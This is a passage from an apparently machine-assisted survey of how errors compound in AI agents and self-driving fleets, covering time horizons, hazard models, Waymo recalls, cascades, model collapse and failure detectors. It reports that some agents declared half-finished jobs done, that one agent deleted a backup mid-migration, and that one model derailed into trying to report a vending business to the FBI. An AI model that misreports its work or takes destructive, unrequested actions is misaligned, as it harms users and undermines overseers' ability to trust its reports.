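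This fitted the data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard would give about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but by its own rule the rate should be squared.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the curve might mix people of different ability.

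In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time:

chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the overall length scale. As the task goes on, the hazard stays constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and a κ of about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower κ. The natural interpretation was that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, and that this effect is much stronger in people than in models.

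That was enough to change Ord's mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant hazard in February 2026, but also warned that horizons at 99% reliability were "deeply uncertain". The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, the log-logistic, and the two differ greatly where there are few data. For example, take an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

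| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Log-logistic with a slope of 1 | 3 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |

An employer who can accept one failure in a hundred could therefore trust this agent with a ten-minute job or with almost nothing, depending on which curve is correct, and the data don't show which one is. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

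### Why the curve cannot settle the question

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) raises the more basic objection that even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether the hazard falls during a task. The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder for an agent than others that take a person just as long.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for the agent and half are hard. The agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 70% chance in each hour of a hard one, no matter how long it has been working.

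| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the overall success rates alone. A drop from 60% to 45% suggests a 25% chance of failing in the second hour. The agent appears to become much more reliable as it works, but its hazard on each task stays constant. At longer lengths, almost all its successes are on the easy tasks, so the overall hazard approaches the 10% hazard of those tasks.

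Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved that every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. Such a curve could also come from tasks on which the hazard rises, if their difficulty varies enough. Hamilton's values of κ are therefore compatible with agents that get worse as a task goes on.

Running the same task several times provides some of the missing information. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 81% and 9%, or 45%. This equals the success rate on two-hour tasks, as it always does when the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises during a task, the chance of two successes equals the success rate on tasks shorter than two hours, and if it falls, the success rate on tasks longer than two hours.

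Zhao applied this test to the repeated runs that METR has published and, in the main analyses, found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. There was some evidence of a rising hazard for leading models, but it is fragile because it depends on which tasks are included. The estimates suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's first dataset and for nine of ten in the larger second dataset, but for none of those ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

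It also depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the success rate falls steeply with length and the hazard appears to rise. Records that show only whether each task succeeded usually aren't enough to test the assumption, however many runs there are.

### The same steps in a longer task

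Zhao tested the assumption directly by giving models chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference on those 24 steps had to come from the length of the task. The first model was Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, with 100 chains and eight attempts at each length.

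The prefix assumption failed in all five comparisons. In the first experiment, the model got the shared 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and in 573 of 800 at the long one, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Three further comparisons on new chains gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. In the same test with chains of 48 and 96 steps, a second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a gap of 31.5 points.

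Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the question. Asking for more answers while the lists stayed the same made little difference. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the gap, and asking for more answers also clearly hurt performance. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's input, far less than the lengths usually studied in long-context research. They also led the model to write more reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of longer input from that of longer reasoning.

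These experiments recorded the individual steps, so Zhao could also examine how the hazard changed within a run. If it were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the average chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points below that square. The hazard therefore rose during at least some chains, even though the model was reasoning. This does not contradict Sinha and colleagues' result, because they tested whether a model repeats errors from its earlier answers, while Zhao's experiment had the model produce the whole chain in one answer.

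When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This is a good reason to divide long jobs into parts, but someone or something has to check each intermediate result before the next part begins.

Both models are small, and neither was using tools or working on files, so the experiments do not show that leading agents become less reliable during a day's programming. But they remove the main reason for believing that agents become more reliable, because they show that the assumption needed to infer a hazard from success rates can fail badly. We do not yet know whether the hazard rises or falls for an agent on real work. Finding out would require tasks of several lengths that begin the same way, and a record of whether each run was still correct at fixed points.

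### False assumptions and derailed runs

All these curves treat failure as a single event, but an agent often makes a mistake early, carries on as if nothing had happened and fails much later. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude models, doing tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks step by step and used a language model to label the causes of failure.

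In one case, a web page loaded slowly behind a pop-up banner. The agent assumed it had reached Mark Johnson's profile, but the screen still showed another user's, so its next actions applied to the wrong person. In another case, the operating system refused a command for lack of permission. The agent missed the refusal and issued more commands that relied on a change that never happened. In a third case, an agent writing database queries assumed that every table had a creation-date column and kept inventing similar columns.

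Each of these agents could have found its error with one simple check soon after making it. Later, the assumption looks like any other fact in the agent's record, and nothing prompts the agent to check it. The pᵗ model doesn't account for this because it gives every step the same chance of failing, whereas in these cases one wrong belief causes a series of failures. It also doesn't account for some failures doing more harm than others. During a database migration, one agent deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, which left no way to recover when the migration failed.

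As tasks got longer, faulty plans and lost information accounted for a growing share of the failures. One common failure was forgetting a condition the user had set at the beginning. The labels are reasonably reliable but not exact. On a sample of 40 runs, the language model's labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

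*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes similar failures in which agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from their goal. It adds that the same model can complete longer tasks when better software manages its memory, tools and retries. Some of a model's apparent error rate is therefore due to the system around it.

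Other failures happen at a particular point for no obvious reason. In seven of Pai and Xian's long MD5 runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. None of the successful runs had this gap. If errors were random, with a small chance at every step, several runs would hardly ever skip the same eight rounds.

Agents sometimes make a mistake during a long task and never recover. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee, each of which is easy on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that derailed. Typically the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and some agents then fell into loops of irrelevant behaviour from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock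 the machine before its order had arrived, concluded that the business had failed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, so a shortage of memory probably did not cause them.

These models are now old, but the pattern shows why the chance of returning to normal matters as much as the chance of going wrong. Suppose an agent derails with probability d at each normal step and recovers with probability r at each derailed one. In the long run, it spends a share

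d/(d + r)

of its steps derailed. With d = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is about 1%. If r is also 0.001, it is 50%, although the agent goes wrong no more often. The same difference separates slow from fast growth of errors in imitation learning.

### What time horizons show about reliability

Time horizons grew quickly during 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for the model that held the record a month earlier. METR's 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had succeeded at most of the available tasks and few were long enough to show its limits.

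In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for compounding error because an agent that can run an automatic check can catch many of its own mistakes, but on open-ended work it may have no such check.

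The general trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. Many of the human times used to calculate the horizons are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ.

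*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A 50% horizon is also a poor measure of an agent's reliability. Even if an agent completed all 31 of METR's longest tasks from January, its true failure rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tasks without a failure. The score also treats all failures alike, whether the agent stops and asks for help or deletes the only backup, and whether it fails in the first minute or at the end.

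Near its horizon, where its success rate is about 50%, a model can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Running the agent again, or taking a vote among several copies, will therefore correct fewer errors than it would with independent attempts.

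## Errors shared by many copies, connected components and later models

Robotaxi fleets, like repeated runs of one agent, are prone to common-cause failure. Thousands of cars run the same software, so a rare situation that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in any other that encounters it.

When cars share an error, more of them fail at the same time, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of a fleet's 4,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, so the fleet averages 0.4 failures a day. If the cars fail independently, five or more will fail on the same day about once in 45 years. If they all fail for the same reason, all 4,000 will fail on the same day about once in 27 years, with no failures on other days. Real fleets fall between these two cases, because a shared error affects only the cars that encounter the situation that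 triggers it.

### Two recalls for closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced some operational fixes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, a pattern that a shared error would produce.

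According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane needs better perception, while one that enters the lane to avoid another hazard needs a better planner. The first remedy addressed both problems with software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance. It began updating the cars on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every car by June 29.

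The incidents continued, with eight between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6 Waymo released another update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It had not finished a remedy by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways. Waymo said the incidents caused no reported collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

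California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department pointed to three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the department lifts the restriction (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

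### One update for every car

When many cars share an error, a single software update can also correct it in all of them. Waymo took 13 days to update all 3,871 affected cars, much faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But an update only helps if the engineers have understood the error. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some that had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car had received the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether that update had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. An update can also introduce a new error into the whole fleet at once, which is a good reason to try it on a few cars first.

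These failures do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In September 2026 the company calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025, over the 271 million miles reported in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026).

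The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to interpret for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

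The crash record is good evidence that the cars have done less harm on average. It is weaker evidence about how they handle closed freeway lanes, which account for very few of the 271 million miles. An average also cannot show how many cars might fail together, since the two imaginary fleets of 4,000 cars have the same failure rate. A regulator therefore needs to look at the largest clusters of failures as well as the rate per mile.

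### Different designs can make the same mistakes

Even the separately designed versions that Avižienis and colleagues recommend can fail together. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million test inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

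Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. A second model is still a useful check, but multiplying the two error rates can greatly overstate the protection it gives. If two models are each wrong on 1% of tasks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 task in 10,000. If the second is instead wrong on half the tasks the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on 1 in 200.

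### Cascades between components

In a cascade, one component's error causes errors in others, even if they share no flaw. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in systems that combine language models with search, tools and other software. They took 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies' own reports. A failure spread and grew through later components in 34% of the incidents. In 51%, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its health checks. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

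One of the companies had a system that answered questions from stored documents. It turned each document and question into a list of numbers (an embedding) and retrieved documents whose numbers were close to the question's. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new embedding model but left the questions on the old one, which made the comparison almost meaningless. The search component still returned the usual number of results, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

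Other cascades spread through shared resources rather than wrong information. When one tool responds slowly, the program that called it holds memory and connections while it waits, leaving less for other requests. In eight of ten such incidents, one slow tool reduced the whole system's throughput by 60% to 80% within minutes.

Circuit breakers are a standard way to contain failures like these. A breaker monitors a component and, if it fails too often, cuts it off for a while and gives the rest of the system a prepared fallback response. Paul and Nandy set the breaker to cut a component off for 30 seconds after five failures in 30 seconds. They built a test system with six components and injected 23 kinds of fault, running each 100 times with and without each protection. The breaker reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4.

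The breaker has to monitor output quality, because a component that returns irrelevant documents reports no error. Paul and Nandy also tested quality checks between components, which caught 73% of silent failures. Giving each component its own memory and connections reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%.

These results come from a single test system that used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now old. The researchers chose the faults from their own list of failure types, so the protections were tested on problems their designers already knew about. Systems with at least three protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this comparison is weak because many engineering teams already use automatic retries with growing delays. They included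 only incidents that users noticed or that alerted an on-call engineer, in systems with at least two AI components, so their share of incidents with a cascade is not the share of all AI failures that cascade.

### Cascades between agents

A team of agents adds more paths for an error because agents read and reuse each other's work. Suppose k other agents read each wrong message, and each of them accepts it and passes it on with probability q. Each error then causes kq more on average. If kq is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is

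1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1/(1 − kq)

With ten readers, each with a 5% chance of accepting an error, one error becomes two on average. At 9% it becomes ten. At 15%, kq (the average number of readers who accept the error from each agent) is above 1, and the error can keep spreading until it reaches most of the team. A small improvement in checking can therefore make a large difference when the team is near that threshold. In this simple calculation, each reader decides independently, which is optimistic when all the agents run the same model.

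*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) tested how well different team structures withstand errors by making some agents produce them. Performance fell least, by 5.5%, in a hierarchy where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two structures without a hierarchy.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving every team the same tools and a comparable budget. They estimated that teams amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent when the agents worked separately and their results were combined unchecked, and 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked the others' work. These factors can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent failed far more than 6% of the tasks, and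 17.2 times that would be more than 100%. They are better evidence for how the structures rank than for how often a team will fail.

The same experiments show that the best structure depends on the task. A coordinator improved performance by 80.9% on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Splitting up such a task adds handovers where information can be lost.

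A coordinator can also spread its own errors, since every other agent relies on it. One alternative is to track where each claim came from, so that a wrong claim doesn't gain credibility through repetition. Paul and Nandy summarise a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues in which a single planted error caused widespread failure in teams of agents. Adding a layer that traced claims to their origins raised the rate of successful defence from 32% to 89%.

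### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Errors can also pass to later models through the data. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it forecasts. For example, a navigation app that predicts a long delay on one road sends drivers elsewhere, and the delay shrinks. Engineers who retrain the app on the new traffic data are training it partly on the effects of its own forecasts.

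Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if

θ = the parameters that minimise the average loss on D(θ)

Retraining a stable model on the data it has produced gives the same model back. Suppose that on a certain road

actual delay = 10 − b × (forecast − 10) minutes

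so that each extra minute in the forecast drives away enough cars to shorten the delay by b minutes. The stable forecast is 10 minutes. If the app starts at 12 and engineers retrain it on the latest delay each time, the forecasts are:

| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 12 | 9 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| b = 1.2 | 12 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 14.1 |

Each retraining halves the error when drivers respond weakly, but increases it when they respond strongly, even though every new model fits the latest data perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, the response is weak enough when b is below 1.

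A model can be stable and still predict badly. Suppose a car predicts that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait, so it doesn't slow down, and she waits because it isn't slowing down. The recording matches the prediction, and a later model trained on many such recordings predicts even more confidently that people will wait. These recordings don't show what pedestrians do when a car gives way. The later model may then be badly wrong about someone who doesn't notice the car.

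*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, studied a similar loop. Police find more crime in the places they patrol, and the software learns from those records and sends police back to the same neighbourhoods. In the researchers' model, patrols could become far more concentrated than the differences in crime justified. Their remedy gave less weight to crimes found where the software was already likely to send police. This works because the department knows where it sent them. A carmaker could likewise record what its cars predicted and did. To see how people respond, it could also have the cars occasionally slow down where that is safe.

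### Models trained on the output of models

Developers increasingly train models on text, images and simulated scenes that other models generated. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, rare cases tend to disappear. Suppose one in 1,000 examples shows a person in a wheelchair crossing the road, and each model learns from 1,000 examples drawn at random from the previous model's output. The chance that the first new dataset contains no such example is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the case is gone, no later model can bring it back. If the process continues long enough, the chance of losing the case is 99.9%, even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly.

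Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this degradation "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, models lose the rare cases. By late collapse, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The researchers demonstrated this in simple statistical models, image generators trained on handwritten digits, and OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

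That experiment replaced all the real data, which developers have little reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, where they added each generation's output to all the earlier data instead of discarding it. For linear regression, they could calculate the difference exactly. If E is the test error that noise causes in the first generation, then after n generations

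error when replacing the data = nE

error when accumulating the data ≤ (π²/6)E ≈ 1.64E

New errors make up a shrinking share of the accumulated data, so their total effect stays finite. Image and molecule generators and small language models trained on children's stories similarly got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but not when it was added to the old.

This result is a strong reply to the idea that generated data must ruin later models, but generated data can still do harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, found that in some regression problems even a very small share of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving the model. The two results use different standards, since an error can stay bounded but stop falling as data is added. The average error can also stay bounded while the model loses rare cases. A developer who trains a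 car on generated traffic should therefore keep the real recordings of unusual events and test on them separately.

### Are cascades unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand in time. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

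Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Other instruments seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure would have been manageable on its own. Perrow thought that adding safety devices often made matters worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also argued that complex systems need local staff who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and he doubted that an organisation could provide both.

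The main objection to Perrow's view is that some organisations seem to run complex, dangerous systems safely. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers, which are complex, fast and dangerous but had remarkably few serious accidents. The crews trained constantly, reported mistakes, checked each other's work and let junior staff halt operations when they saw a problem. Perrow's defenders reply that a good record may partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of alarming near-accidents involving US nuclear weapons, even though their safety record had appeared excellent.

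The sociologist Andrew Hopkins added in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that the theory has no clear measure of complexity or coupling, so it is hard to test, and that it explains only a small share of accidents. Even Three Mile Island had a precedent in 1977, when a valve stuck open at the similar Davis-Besse plant and operators also cut back the cooling. The warning from that incident never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

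The closed-lane incidents fit Hopkins's account better than Perrow's. Waymo had known about the problem since April, and it recurred because the fixes were inadequate, not because several small failures combined unpredictably. The circuit-breaker experiments also count against the strongest version of Perrow's argument, because they show that engineers can loosen the coupling between components and stop many cascades early. But the researchers tested only faults they had already identified, and Perrow's argument is about combinations that nobody has thought to test.

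## Detecting an error before it does harm

A backup or a circuit breaker helps only if something detects the error in time. Errors in forecasting a pedestrian's movements are hard to detect early, because nobody can compare the forecast with what she does until she has done it. Detectors therefore check for indirect signs of error, such as low confidence, disagreement between models, unfamiliar input or a resemblance to earlier failures.

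A detector usually produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary situations that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUROC, a common summary, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary case. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

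### Calibrated confidence

The simplest detector uses the confidence that a classifier attaches to its own answer. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that 90% of the objects it labels with 90% confidence have the correct label. Neural networks are often overconfident. Engineers can correct this with temperature scaling, which changes how the network turns its raw score z for each class into a probability:

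P(class c) = exp(z_c/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all classes)

Normally T is 1. Engineers choose a new T that makes the probabilities match the model's accuracy on recordings they kept out of training. If an object's raw scores are 4 for "bicycle" and 0 for "pedestrian", the confidence in "bicycle" is 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2. The label stays the same, but the planner receives a better estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

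Calibration describes an average, so it is of limited use for detecting individual errors. If 95% of labels are right, a classifier that reports 95% confidence for every object is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which labels are wrong. A classifier's average confidence can also match its overall accuracy even if it is overconfident in rain and underconfident in sunshine. And because T comes from recorded situations, confidence can stop matching accuracy in new ones.

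### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. All of them receive the same input, and the spread of their answers is the warning score. Dropout, a version that needs less computation, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random.

The spread among an ensemble's forecasts reveals only the errors that its networks don't share. Suppose five networks all predict that a pedestrian will wait, and their forecasts of her position lie within 30 centimetres of each other. If she crosses, all five may be off by 3 metres, and the small spread will have given no warning. Networks trained on the same recordings are likely to share such errors.

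Disagreement works better for detecting hardware faults. Radiation or a power spike can corrupt a calculation without crashing the program. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues) describes a detector called DiverseAV that runs two copies of the same driving software and gives them alternate sensor frames. Two consecutive camera frames show almost the same scene, so healthy copies should give similar steering, throttle and brake commands. But the frames' bits can be very different (when a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in all three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change), so a hardware fault will usually affect the two copies differently.

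DiverseAV runs two copies of one driving model, each on half the frames, so it needs twice the memory but no extra processor. Jha and colleagues tested it by injecting faults into the processors of a simulated car. For faults in the graphics processors, 87% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 87% of the dangerous faults. For a detector that looked for sudden changes in the commands of a single copy, 17% of alarms were correct, and it caught 52% of the dangerous faults. DiverseAV raised no alarms in runs without a fault. It was not designed for broken sensors or unfamiliar scenes, where both copies would probably make the same mistake.

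### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can test whether a scene is unfamiliar by fitting a probability distribution to the numbers that a network computes internally for each training scene. A detector then scores a new scene by how improbable the network's numbers for it are under that distribution.

A test that detects novel inputs doesn't necessarily detect errors. A car can pass a carnival float without difficulty, yet fail at an ordinary junction because another driver does something unexpected. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested novelty scores on VAD, an end-to-end driving system. It counted a failure when VAD's planned path was more than 2 metres from the human driver's on average, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. VAD failed on 31% of 5,119 recorded frames. Novelty scores were practically useless for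 detecting these failures, with an AUROC of 0.50 using features from the front camera and 0.53 using the system's bird's-eye view, where 0.5 is chance.

The same kind of test did better, at 0.64 to 0.73, on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes. An unusual road layout is probably harder to map. But VAD's plans differed from the human driver's more often in distance along the road than in sideways position, and a car's speed can vary on any road.

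### Learning to predict failure

Engineers can also train a model on the system's past failures. The model takes in data about the scene and the car and outputs the probability that the system will soon fail.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict a driving model's failures up to two seconds ahead, without waiting for accidents. They first trained the driving model on one third of about 150,000 recorded sequences. They then ran it on another third, because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on the examples it was trained on, and labelled a moment as a failure if the model's steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's. They trained the second network on these labels and tested it on the last third.

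Hecker and colleagues then calculated the effect of having a person take over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk. This prevented more failures than handing over at regular intervals or when the uncertainty estimated by dropout was highest. With a person driving a quarter of the time, the gain in safety over regular handovers was 19% when a failure meant differing from the human driver by 5 degrees or 2 km/h, and 154% when it meant differing by 10 degrees or 5 km/h. Some of the failures at junctions may have been safe turns in another direction, because the driving model did not know the planned route.

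A group at the Technical University of Munich used real interventions instead. According to TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars*, the group and BMW analysed about 2,500 situations on public roads in which a test driver took over from the car. A neural network learned to recognise the patterns that came before a takeover. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, reports the accuracy for each type of input:

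| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering and other data on the car's movement | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

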